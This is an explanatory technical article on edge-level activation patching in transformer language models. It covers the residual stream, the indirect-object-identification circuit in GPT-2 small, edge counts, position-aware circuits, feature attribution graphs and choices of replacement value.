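# Edge-level patching in transformers: switching off attention-head outputs and the connections between components

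## A transformer as a sum of parts, and what it means to switch one off

Edge-level patching is a method for finding out which parts of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind GPT-2 and most later language models, produce a given behaviour, and through which internal connections. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces one internal value with another that lacks some piece of information, and measures how much the output changes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as the study of a network's inner computations and their translation into algorithms that people can understand. The paper sorts the field's methods into those that only observe a network and those that, like patching, alter it to see what changes.

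The method relies on one fact about the architecture: the parts of a transformer pass information to each other by adding vectors together.

### From tokens to logits

A GPT-type language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, which in GPT-2 also encodes the token's position in the sequence. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector kept at each position. Every component adds its output to this vector, and later components read from it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own. The vector has hundreds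 of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP works on each position separately, so only the heads move information between positions. At each position, the MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream.

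A head computes three shorter vectors from the stream $x_i$ at each position $i$: a query $q_i = x_i W_Q$, a key $k_i = x_i W_K$ and a value $v_i = x_i W_V$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$a_{i,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head's output at position $i$ is then the weighted sum of the values, mapped back to the width of the stream:

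$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, v_j W_O$$

The weights $a_{i,j}$ are the attention pattern. Queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, while the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it takes from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the final position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

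The transformer also applies layer normalisation before every component and before the unembedding. This operation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. It keeps training stable, but it makes the description in the next few paragraphs slightly inexact.

### What the sum allows

Write $o_{k,i}$ for the output of component $k$ at position $i$, and $e_i$ for the embedding. The input to a later component $c$ at that position, before normalisation, is

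$$x_i^{(c)} = e_i + \sum_{k \text{ before } c} o_{k,i}$$

So anyone who knows what component $k$ would have put out on some other prompt, say $o'_{k,i}$, can build the input that $c$ would have received had that one component behaved differently and everything else stayed as it was:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(c)} = x_i^{(c)} - o_{k,i} + o'_{k,i}$$

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. Apart from constant bias terms, the vector from which it computes its prediction is the sum of the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs, or 157 terms in all. The usual description of attention stacks the results of all heads in a layer and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that cutting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block and adding the products gives exactly the same result, so each head can be treated as having its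 own output.

The replacement can go into the stream, where every later component receives it, or into the input of one component $c$ only, while the others still receive the old value. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe edge patching as a direct use of this additivity, because the connection from $k$ to $c$ is one term in the sum that forms $c$'s input, and a researcher can change that term alone.

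Layer normalisation complicates this because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole sum, so replacing one term slightly rescales all the others. If the standard deviation stayed constant, the operation would be linear apart from a fixed shift, and researchers could fold it into the neighbouring weights. Elhage and colleagues set it aside on those grounds, "up to a variable scaling". Patching experiments don't need that approximation, because the researcher replaces the term before the normalisation and the model then recomputes the normalisation. Since the scale depends on every term, patching two components together can change the output by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. The softmax in the heads and the nonlinear function in the MLPs also contribute to this.

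### The basic experiment

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard test case, which is how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary is the indirect object and John the subject. It can be solved by picking the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated many such sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 English first names, each a single token long.

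The model's score was the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Its mean over 100,000 sentences was 3.56, and the model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of them. A softmax turns a difference between logits into a ratio of probabilities, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

A single logit has no absolute meaning, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The difference between two logits is unaffected by such a shift. It also cancels whatever raises both names equally, such as the information that some name should come next, so it measures the choice between the two. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared metrics on several tasks and recommended logit difference over the probability of the correct answer,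 partly because probability can miss components that work against that answer.

Patching also needs a counterfactual input, a prompt that matches the original but lacks the information of interest. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated random ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The grammar and the positions of the names stay the same, but no name occurs twice, so nothing in the sentence singles out one answer.

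The experiment then goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the original input and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on the counterfactual input and store the activations, that is, the output of each component at each position.
3. Run it on the original input again. When the computation reaches the chosen component at the chosen position, overwrite its output with the stored one. Everything after that point recomputes as usual.
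4. Record the new logit difference and compare it with the old, averaging over many pairs of sentences.

The model's weights never change. If the logit difference falls, the rest of the model was using something in the original output that favoured "Mary". If it rises, the component was working against "Mary". If it stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the component may have produced the same output on both prompts, nothing later may have depended on that output, or another component may have compensated for the loss. Besides the stored value from a counterfactual prompt, the replacement can be zero or an average over many prompts.

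Because the final stream is the sum above and the logits are linear in it, apart from normalisation, each component's output contributes directly to the logit difference. Ferrando and colleagues calculate this contribution by multiplying the output by the unembedding vectors of the two names and subtracting, which takes less computation than patching. But the result is close to zero for a head in an early layer whose output matters only because a later head uses it, and the IOI task depends on such heads. Patching in the stream captures both direct and indirect influence.

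The choice of counterfactual strongly affects what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version locates those that track the language. For IOI they list several alternatives to changing every name. One makes Mary the giver in the second clause, which changes the right answer but keeps the names and their order in the first clause. Another swaps the order of the names but keeps the same answer, so an effect points to components that track the names' positions. A head that signals only that a name comes next would give much the same output on all these prompts, so patching it would have almost no effect. This is useful for studying how the model chooses between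 names, but it doesn't show that the head is inactive.

The direction of a patch determines what it tests. The steps above put a counterfactual value into the original run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. This tests whether the original value was necessary. Zhang and Nanda describe the reverse, denoising, which puts an original value into the counterfactual run and tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer. If a component C needs signals from both A and B, noising either one breaks the behaviour, while denoising A alone achieves nothing because B is still wrong. If either signal is enough for C, the behaviour survives noising A because B is still intact, and denoising either one restores the answer.

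### What an attention pattern leaves open

Looking at the attention pattern would be much less work. If a head at the final position puts most of its weight on "Mary" and the model then outputs "Mary", the head seems to explain the answer.

The IOI work contains a counterexample, two kinds of heads that have opposite effects on the output but can't be told apart from a plot of where they attend. Wang and colleagues found a few heads in the last layers, which they called Name Mover Heads, that attend strongly from the final position to the correct name, with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output. They also found two Negative Name Mover Heads, which have the same kind of attention pattern but write in the opposite direction, lowering the score of whichever name they attend to. Switching off a Name Mover's direct contribution to the logits lowers the logit difference, and doing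 the same to a Negative Name Mover raises it.

This follows from the formula for the head's output, in which the weight $a_{i,j}$ multiplies the vector $v_j W_O$ but gives no information about that vector's length or direction. The vector may point towards the logit of "Mary", away from it, or in a direction that no later component uses. An intervention directly tests what the model's behaviour depends on. Ferrando and colleagues report that the field generally considers raw attention weights an unfaithful explanation of that behaviour.

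The attention patterns are still useful. Patching finds that a head matters on a given set of prompts, but it doesn't reveal what the head does. After finding heads by patching, Wang and colleagues went back to the attention patterns to work out what each one did.

### From causal mediation to circuits

The logic of the experiment is older than transformers. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013), which dates from 2001, the computer scientist Judea Pearl discusses a drug that gives some patients a headache. They take aspirin for the headache, and the aspirin also affects the disease. The drug therefore affects recovery both directly and indirectly, through the mediator, aspirin. To isolate the indirect effect, Pearl imagines withholding the drug from a patient while giving them as much aspirin as they would have taken if they were on the drug.

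He then generalises from mediators to paths. Take a system in which $x$ affects $z$, both affect $w$, and $z$ and $w$ affect the outcome $y$. To isolate the influence that runs from $x$ to $z$ to $w$ to $y$, one cannot hold $z$ or $w$ fixed, since both have to vary. Pearl instead feeds each function a mixture of new and old arguments:

$$y = f_Y\big(z^*,\; f_W(f_Z(x),\, x^*)\big)$$

where the stars mark values from before the change. The new $z$ reaches $w$ but doesn't reach $y$ directly. Put a transformer component in place of each function and the terms of its input sum in place of the arguments, and this is edge patching. For Pearl the construction was mostly hypothetical, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated, and he notes that data cannot in general settle the effect along this particular path even under favourable assumptions. A neural network has no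 such problem, as one can run it on the same input as often as one likes.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought the idea to transformer language models. They were dissatisfied with probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read some property off a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, perhaps by coincidence, but not that the model uses it. One of their examples is the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1. To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set a single neuron or attention head to the value it would take with "man", as in the third step of the experiment above.

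When they applied this to the heads of GPT-2 small, on sentences about pronouns and occupations, intervening on 10 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144. They replaced the heads' attention weights rather than their outputs, so the result concerns where the heads attend. They also use terms differently from later circuit work. Their "indirect effect" of a word through a head is the head's total effect, because everything downstream responds to the change. In later work, a head's direct effect travels along only one edge.

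Wang and colleagues present their technique as a generalisation of this work, and use it to find a circuit. They treat the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the interactions between them as edges, and define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In earlier work on vision models the nodes were features, meaningful directions in a network's activations, so a circuit of heads is coarser. To test a proposed circuit, one runs the model with everything outside the subgraph switched off and checks whether it still does the task. For the IOI circuit, 26 of the 144 heads stay on, and so do all the MLP layers, on which Wang and colleagues did not intervene. The output of such a run depends on the values that replace the missing parts, so any claim about a circuit also depends on how the rest of the model is switched off.

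## Which parts can be switched off: layers, heads, edges and positions

The IOI circuit is a set of attention heads, each treated as one piece. A researcher can also divide the same model into larger or smaller pieces, from the output of an entire layer down to one component's contribution to one head's input at one token. Testing smaller pieces lets the researcher answer more specific questions, but there are far more of them to test.

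### From a layer to a single input

The coarsest pieces in common use are whole attention layers, each with all its heads, and whole MLPs. GPT-2 small has 24 of these. Patching them one at a time shows at what depth the model performs a given computation, and in a very small model the connections between them can be enough to work out the algorithm. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. They treated each model as a graph with six nodes: the input, two attention layers, two MLPs and the readout. Counting query, key and value inputs separately, the graph has 23 edges. They replaced the vector on one edge at a time with its average over a batch and measured how much the prediction changed. In networks that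 had learned to predict from the frequency of each state so far, the first attention layer averaged over the sequence, the first MLP turned the average into a prediction, and the current state played almost no part.

In GPT-2 small, patching a whole layer is too coarse to show what each head does, because the layer's 12 heads can have opposing effects. If one head makes the correct name more likely and another in the same layer makes it less likely, patching the layer measures only their net effect, so the heads have to be patched one at a time to measure each effect.

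Patching heads one by one can also miss heads that perform the same function. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (not the Wang of the IOI study), sorted GPT-2's heads into communities by how strongly their weights connect them. One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Wang gave the model a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy, and measured how much better it predicted the copy than the first block. Switching off the five induction heads removed 60.8% of that improvement, and switching off all 30 heads removed 94.7%. Switching off random groups of the same size, spread over the same layers, removed a median of 1.9%. Switching off any one of the other 25 heads had almost no effect, so a head-by-head search would have missed them.

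A head runs at every token, so patching it everywhere doesn't show at which positions its output affects the result. In IOI sentences, some heads matter at the second "John" and others at the last word. Knowing the position also narrows down what must have happened earlier in the model. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the next number should be above 41. They found MLPs at the last position that favour the later years. An MLP gets no input from other positions, so some attention head must have brought the "41" there, and they searched for heads that feed these MLPs.

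That search requires patching edges, because patching a head's whole output can't distinguish a head that writes to the logits from one that feeds an MLP or influences another head. Hanna and colleagues patched only the connections into the MLPs and found heads that contribute through those MLPs. Many of these heads also affect the logits directly, though more weakly than the MLPs do.

A list of the right nodes can therefore still leave most of the computation unspecified. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this in 75 circuits from five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits were for a task in which the model is given "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". They extracted the circuits with ACDC, a method from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy and colleagues, 2023) that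 patches edges one after another and drops those with little effect. They then ran each circuit once with only the selected edges and once with every outgoing edge of any node that had at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second run, so for some circuits most of that run's accuracy came from edges that ACDC had dropped.

A list of edges is more specific than a list of heads, but it is also less stable. When Makou and colleagues repeated the extraction under the same conditions, they got different sets of edges that worked equally well, so a given list may be one of several that would work.

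An edge into a head can still affect both where the head attends, through its query or key, and what it moves, through its value. Splitting the edge into separate query, key and value edges distinguishes these effects. In induction, for example, an earlier head writes at each position which token came just before. The induction head reads this in its keys and compares it with the current token in its query. It then attends to the position after the current token's earlier occurrence and copies the token at that position. In GPT-2 small, judging by Wang's map, the strongest writer into the keys of all five induction heads is head 11 of layer 4, which attends to the previous token. A single merged edge would link this head to an induction head without showing that it directs the induction head's attention and doesn't supply the copied token.

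### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

The number of edges follows from the rule that a component can read whatever earlier components have written. Number the layers from 0 to 11. Before layer $i$ the stream contains the embedding and the outputs of $i$ earlier layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, so a head in layer $i$ has $13i + 1$ possible senders. Over the 12 layers this adds up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{11}(13i+1) = 13 \cdot 66 + 12 = 870$$

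Each layer has 12 heads with three inputs each, which gives $870 \times 36 = 31{,}320$ edges into heads. Each layer's MLP can read everything its heads can, plus the outputs of those 12 heads, so the MLPs receive $870 + 12 \times 12 = 1{,}014$ edges. The logits receive one edge for each of the 157 terms in the final stream. The total is 32,491. With one input per head instead of three, the heads receive $870 \times 12 = 10{,}440$ edges and the total falls to 11,611.

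| Sender | Into queries, keys and values | Into MLPs | Into the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 432 | 12 | 1 |
| Heads | 28,512 | 936 | 144 |
| MLPs | 2,376 | 66 | 12 |
| All | 31,320 | 1,014 | 157 |

Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, give the same count for any model with $B$ layers of $H$ heads:

$$(H+1)B + 1 + \sum_{i=0}^{B-1}\Big(3H\big[(H+1)i+1\big] + (H+1)i + 1 + H\Big)$$

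Edges into attention heads make up 96% of all edges in GPT-2 small, and their number grows with the square of both the depth and the number of heads per layer.

Papers on the same model still report slightly different totals. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, also count 32,491 edges, and explain a discrepancy with another paper's graph by "placeholder edges". A program that treats a head's query, key and value as separate nodes needs these bookkeeping edges to link them to the head's output, and counting one for each would add $3 \times 144 = 432$. Splitting the embedding into a token part and a position part gives every reader one more sender, which adds 445 edges. A study that leaves out the MLPs has only the 28,512 edges between heads, plus any it counts from the embedding or to the logits. The number of nodes also varies, from 156 heads and MLPs to 158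 with the embedding and the logits.

If a circuit was first described as a set of components, its number of edges depends on further choices. Conmy and colleagues redrew the Greater-Than circuit of Hanna and colleagues with separate queries, keys and values. The original description allowed all earlier layers to feed the queries of certain heads in the middle of the model, and those edges alone would have outnumbered all the others. Conmy and colleagues compromised by letting only the early MLPs feed those queries, which gave a circuit of 262 edges. On a subset of the prompts, the redrawn circuit put 72 percentage points more probability on valid years than on invalid ones, compared with 84 for the full model.

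All these counts include every connection that the architecture permits, however weak. Wang estimated which ones are strong from the weights alone, without running a prompt. If $W$ is the matrix through which one component writes to the stream and $R$ the matrix through which another reads from it, the coupling coefficient is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\, \lVert W \rVert_F}$$

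where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. $C$ is large when the directions that the sender writes to are those that the reader amplifies. Of the 28,512 edges between heads, 1,051 stood out from others of the same type and distance, at a false discovery rate of 5%. A strong coupling makes communication possible on some input. It doesn't mean that the model uses the connection on a given prompt, which is what patching tests.

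The two kinds of evidence can disagree. In Wang's map of GPT-2, the selected edges span a median of five layers, against four for all possible pairs of heads, so long connections are common. Wei and colleagues, working mainly with speech models, trained a mask that turns edges on or off. After noticing that it removed most edges from early layers into queries and keys, they dropped all edges into heads except those from the most recent two layers' worth of senders. In HuBERT, a speech encoder, this reduced the resulting circuits' accuracy at identifying vowels from 89.2% to 84.5%. Removing the older inputs to the MLPs as well reduced it to 42.2%. Many long connections into heads may therefore exist without being needed for a given task, while the MLPs depend on theirs. However, the mask was trained for each task and can compensate for missing edges in ways that a single patch on the unmodified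 model cannot.

### Adding token positions

So far, each edge has represented a connection at every token position at once. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each component a separate node at each position. For IOI prompts in which the indirect object comes first, the paper reports an average of about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

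The figure for GPT-2 small can be checked roughly by counting edges. A prompt of 16 tokens has $16 \times 32{,}491 = 519{,}856$ edges within positions. It also has crossing edges, which run inside an attention head from one position to a later one. Haklay and colleagues count three of these for each head and each pair of positions, for the query, key and value. With 144 heads and 120 pairs, that adds $3 \times 144 \times 120 = 51{,}840$ edges, for a total of 571,696. A prompt of 17 tokens has 611,099. The published average lies between these two totals, which is consistent with IOI prompts being about 16 to 17 tokens long.

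Crossing edges make up 9% of all edges at 16 tokens, but their number grows with the square of the prompt's length while the number of other edges grows in proportion to it, so crossing edges are the majority beyond about 150 tokens. Some edges in the full graph can be ruled out without testing them. For example, nothing the last layer writes at an earlier token can reach the prediction at the final token.

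Such numbers are worth accepting because adding up an edge's effects over positions can give the wrong ranking. Suppose that patching an edge changes the score by 100 at one token and by −100 at another. The sum is zero, so the edge looks irrelevant even though its effects are the largest in the model. Summing can also rank an edge too high, when its small effects at every token add up to more than another edge's large effect at a single token.

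Haklay and colleagues tested how much the treatment of position changes which edges rank highest in GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using gradient-based estimates of each edge's effect. They ranked the edges twice, once letting positive and negative effects cancel across positions and once adding up their absolute values. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with only 3.9% between subsets of the data ranked by the same method. Comparing the sum over positions with the largest effect at any one position gave a similar result, 17.5% against 3.6%. So most of the top edges are the same either way, but about one in six depends on how the researcher treats position.

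### Models with different wiring

The sums above assume GPT-2's order of operations, in which the heads of a layer write to the stream before its MLP reads from it. Some later models, including the Pythia models that Makou and colleagues used, run the heads and MLP in parallel. Both read the stream as it was at the start of the layer, so no edge can run from a head to the MLP in the same layer. In a model of GPT-2 small's size, this removes 12 edges per layer, or 144 in all, and leaves 32,347. This is a tiny share of the total, but it limits which circuits are possible, because a head that collects a number for an MLP to process has to be at least one layer below that MLP.

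In the standard design, every attention head computes its own query, key and value. Many newer models save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one key and one value but keep separate queries. Each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers has 32 queries but only 8 keys and 8 values, so four heads share each key. Replacing the input to a key therefore changes the attention patterns of all four heads.

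A researcher can get around this by giving each head its own copy of the shared key and patching one copy. The result shows which head relies on the key. But the model has no separate connection there, so no earlier component could cause the same change by writing to the residual stream. Patching the shared key tests a change that could occur, but it doesn't show which of the four heads was responsible for the effect.

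Treating keys and values as shared between heads also roughly halves the number of edges. With separate keys and values, Llama-3-8B has 96 head inputs per layer and 1,592,881 edges per position. With shared ones, it has 48 head inputs per layer and 805,681 edges per position. Haklay and colleagues report an average of 25.7 million edges, which fits prompts of about 16 tokens if each head has its own key and value, so their graph appears to ignore the sharing. It helps to check how keys and values were counted before comparing circuit sizes between GPT-2 and a Llama model, because the same fraction of edges can represent very different numbers of real connections.

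### Neurons and subspaces

Even an edge into one input at one token can carry several signals. A head in GPT-2 small writes a vector of 768 numbers, but computes it from a weighted average of value vectors with 64 entries each, so the output can carry up to 64 independent signals. In the IOI circuit, some heads pass on information about both a name and its position. Patching such a head, or any edge out of it, replaces both kinds of information together.

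An MLP divides naturally into neurons. Each neuron takes the residual stream's component along one fixed direction, applies the nonlinear function to that number, and adds a multiple of another fixed direction back to the stream. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer and 66 pairs of layers, so it has $66 \times 3{,}072^2$, or about 623 million, edges from neurons to neurons in later layers.

That many connections can't be patched individually, so Wang screened them by their weights. The coupling coefficient of two neurons is the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. In GPT-2 small, 140,927 pairs have a coefficient above 0.2, compared with 14 expected if the directions were random. On ordinary text, the activations of pairs above 0.5 had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. The alignment is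 therefore not due to chance, though a correlation doesn't show that one neuron drives the other.

Heads have no such natural units. One can rotate the 64 coordinates of a head's value vectors and undo the rotation in its output matrix, and the head behaves exactly as before. Patching the seventh coordinate would thus test an arbitrary direction. A researcher can instead choose a subspace, a set of directions within the vector, and replace only the part of the output that lies in it:

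$$\tilde{o} = o - oP + o'P$$

Here $o$ is the original output, $o'$ the output on the counterfactual input, and $P$ the matrix that projects onto the subspace. The rest of the vector keeps its original value. One can also patch a subspace of the whole residual stream in this way. Wang cites Tang and colleagues (2026), who did this in Llama-3-8B and found that about 70 dimensions carried most of the effect of the task information in the prompt's examples.

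It is hard to choose $P$ and to show that it isolates one signal. Wang selected two directions in the stream that most heads read or write and that carry position more than content, then deleted them before every layer. In GPT-2 small, this removed 92.3% of the model's improvement on repeated sequences, while deleting two random directions removed 0.2%. Wang calls the subspace critical to induction, which is fair for GPT-2 small, but deleting it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of loss).

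In the three Pythia models, the same operation removed 86% to 96% of the improvement but raised the loss on ordinary text by 8 to 10 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. A model with that much added loss can hardly predict text at all, so its failure to copy is weak evidence about induction in particular.

### Learned features, and the problem of attention

Researchers can also learn meaningful directions from data. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A transcoder uses a similar method to predict a whole MLP's output from its input. The dictionary directions are called features, and researchers can often tell what a feature stands for by looking at the text where it is active, which is much harder to do with a head.

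The attribution graphs that researchers have drawn since 2025 use features as nodes. Each graph describes a single prompt. It shows which features were active at which token and how much each contributed to later features and to the output. To make those contributions easy to compute, the method holds the attention patterns and the scaling in layer normalisation at the values they had on that prompt. With transcoders in place of the MLPs, everything between two features is then addition and matrix multiplication. The contribution of a feature $f$ at position $j$ to a feature $g$ at position $i$ is

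$$a_f \; d_f \, M_{j \to i} \, r_g$$

where $a_f$ is the activation of $f$, $d_f$ the direction it writes, $r_g$ the direction $g$ reads, and $M_{j \to i}$ the combined effect of all routes through the stream and the fixed heads. Two signals that pass through one head now appear as separate edges, and the inside of an MLP is no longer a black box. The researcher doesn't need a counterfactual prompt to draw the graph either.

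One drawback of a graph of this kind is that it describes a copy of the model with learned parts. Wang notes that a dictionary introduces reconstruction error, while a map of heads and neurons does not. Haklay and colleagues also point out that in the sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues (2025), an edge can join two features that have no direct connection in the model's computation graph. They add that Marks and colleagues tested faithfulness only for nodes.

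Fixing the attention patterns is more serious, because it removes part of the explanation. In an IOI sentence, the Name Mover Heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. A graph with fixed patterns would show a strong contribution from the token "Mary" to the logit of "Mary" and would look complete. But it would omit how the queries and keys direct those heads to "Mary" and away from "John", which is how the model solves the task. An edge patch into the query doesn't have this problem, since the model recomputes the attention pattern after the patch.

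A head's attention can be broken down in its own right. The score between positions $i$ and $j$, before scaling and softmax, depends on the two stream vectors through a single matrix, $W_Q W_K^\top$. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied singular value decomposition to this matrix, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple terms. Leaving out the bias terms, which they handle by adding a constant entry to each vector, the score becomes

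$$x_i W_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k\, (x_i u_k)(x_j v_k)$$

Each term detects one direction $u_k$ at the attending position and one direction $v_k$ at the position it attends to, with strength $\sigma_k$. These directions come from the head's weights, so nobody has to choose or train them.

Franco and Crovella found that on IOI prompts a few terms make up most of the score. They treated as noise the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less, which usually left 20 or fewer terms, often only two or three. They then calculated how much each earlier head had written along the remaining directions. Without filtering out the noise, almost every head would seem connected to every other, because most earlier heads write at least something into the space from which a later head computes its queries or keys.

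The result is a communication graph of GPT-2 small's attention heads, based on one forward pass for each of 256 IOI prompts. Its edges are calculated contributions, which can miss the effect of intermediate layers that remove or compensate for a signal between sender and reader. Franco and Crovella therefore also intervened on the signals, and report that the edges generally do affect the model's ability to complete the sentences. The graph leaves out MLPs, and they traced only from heads that place more than half their attention on a single token other than the first. It also explains attention scores one pair of tokens at a time, although the softmax makes each attention weight depend on the scores of all the other tokens.

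A successor, ACC++ (Franco and colleagues, 2026), also traces circuits from these singular vectors in a single forward pass. Makou and colleagues describe the resulting circuits for individual IOI prompts as falling into recurring families. Most IOI studies average the effect of a patch over many templates, so their results can combine several different routes to the same answer.

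## Switching off a head's output at a chosen token position

A researcher can replace one attention head's output at one token position and let the rest of the computation run as usual. With 144 heads and a 16-token IOI prompt, there are 144 × 16 = 2,304 such patches. Wang and colleagues report that the 26 heads in the IOI circuit make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs, which is consistent with prompts of about 16 tokens if each head is counted at only one position.

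### What changes after the patch

Head 9.9 (head 9 of layer 9, with both counts starting from zero) is one of the Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name to the output at the last token. To switch it off there, the researcher runs the model until every head in layer 9 has computed its output, then replaces head 9.9's term in the stream at that position. The streams at all other positions keep their values, as do the outputs of the other heads in layer 9, which read the stream before 9.9 wrote to it. The model then recomputes the MLP of layer 9 from the changed stream, followed by the heads and MLPs of layers 10 and 11.

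Patching a head at the last token can't affect other positions, because heads attend only to the current and earlier positions. If the researcher patches a head at the second "John" instead, heads in later layers can carry the change through their keys and values to any later position, but not to an earlier one.

The resulting change in the logit difference is the head's total effect at that position. This total includes effects through every later component, along with any changes in those components that offset the missing output.

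Zhang and Nanda swept over every head and position in a four-layer attention-only model. Given a Python function definition that lists its arguments and documentation that describes two of them, the model had to name the next one. They replaced that argument's name in the definition with a random word, then restored one head's output at one position at a time, over 200 prompts. Nearly all the head-position pairs that stood out were at two positions: heads 0.0, 0.1 and 0.5 at the argument's name in the definition, and heads 2.3, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.6 at the last token. The layer-0 heads write their output many words before the prediction, so their effect must pass through some later head, which the sweep doesn't identify.

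Averaging these results over prompts makes sense only if a position has the same role in every prompt. The original and counterfactual inputs therefore need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions. This is one reason IOI studies use single-token names.

### What to put in the head's place

A replacement can hurt the model's performance in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion, the effect the researcher wants to measure, removes information about the prompt that later components needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model may treat the prompt as if it were a different one, or it may receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

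The oldest method replaces the head's output with zero. Suppose a head writes about 5 along some direction whenever a name comes next, plus 1 for one name and minus 1 for another. Setting the output to zero removes both the difference between the names and the shared 5. Wang and colleagues suggest that later components may depend on such a constant as if it were a bias term, and they found that zeros gave noisy results.

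Wang and colleagues used averages instead. Averaging a head's output over a reference set keeps the information that is constant across the set and removes the information that varies, so the choice of set determines what the experiment tests. An average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that some name occurs twice, because every IOI prompt repeats a name. They therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, which keeps the information that a name comes next but not that one is a duplicate.

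Averaging over sentences with different structures also mixes grammatical roles, because the tenth word may be a verb in one sentence and a preposition in the next. Wang and colleagues took a separate mean for each template, so that the replacement keeps the grammatical role of the position. Even then, a mean can be unlike anything the head produces. If the head writes one of a hundred names, for example, its mean output is a weak mixture of them all. According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chan and colleagues (2022) objected to both zeros and means because they take the model too far from activations that can actually occur.

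A value from a matched counterfactual input is at least a real output of that head. Patching it in changes only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of counterfactual affects which heads are detected. Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" in IOI prompts to "Mary" and then restored heads' original outputs. They detected only one of the three Name Movers, along with three of the four S-Inhibition Heads, which steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name. When they replaced both names in the first clause with random ones, they detected all three Name Movers and none of the S-Inhibition Heads.

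A counterfactual value can also conflict with the rest of the run, since the patched head may carry information about "Alice" while the others still carry information about "Mary". Li and Janson add that someone has to design matched prompts for each task, which may be impossible for more general behaviour. The replacement value can also leak useful information about the original prompt, because the matched prompt shares most of its words. Resampling, which takes the value from a random other prompt, avoids the design work and the leak but makes conflicts more likely.

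Unlike the other replacements, Gaussian noise usually goes into the input, where researchers add it to the embeddings of the important words. The noise typically has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Researchers then restore single components to their original values, or take one component's value from the noisy run. This method needs no counterfactual prompt, but the noisy embedding may not correspond to any word. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the result is very sensitive to the amount of noise, and that with slightly less of it the model can still produce the right answer.

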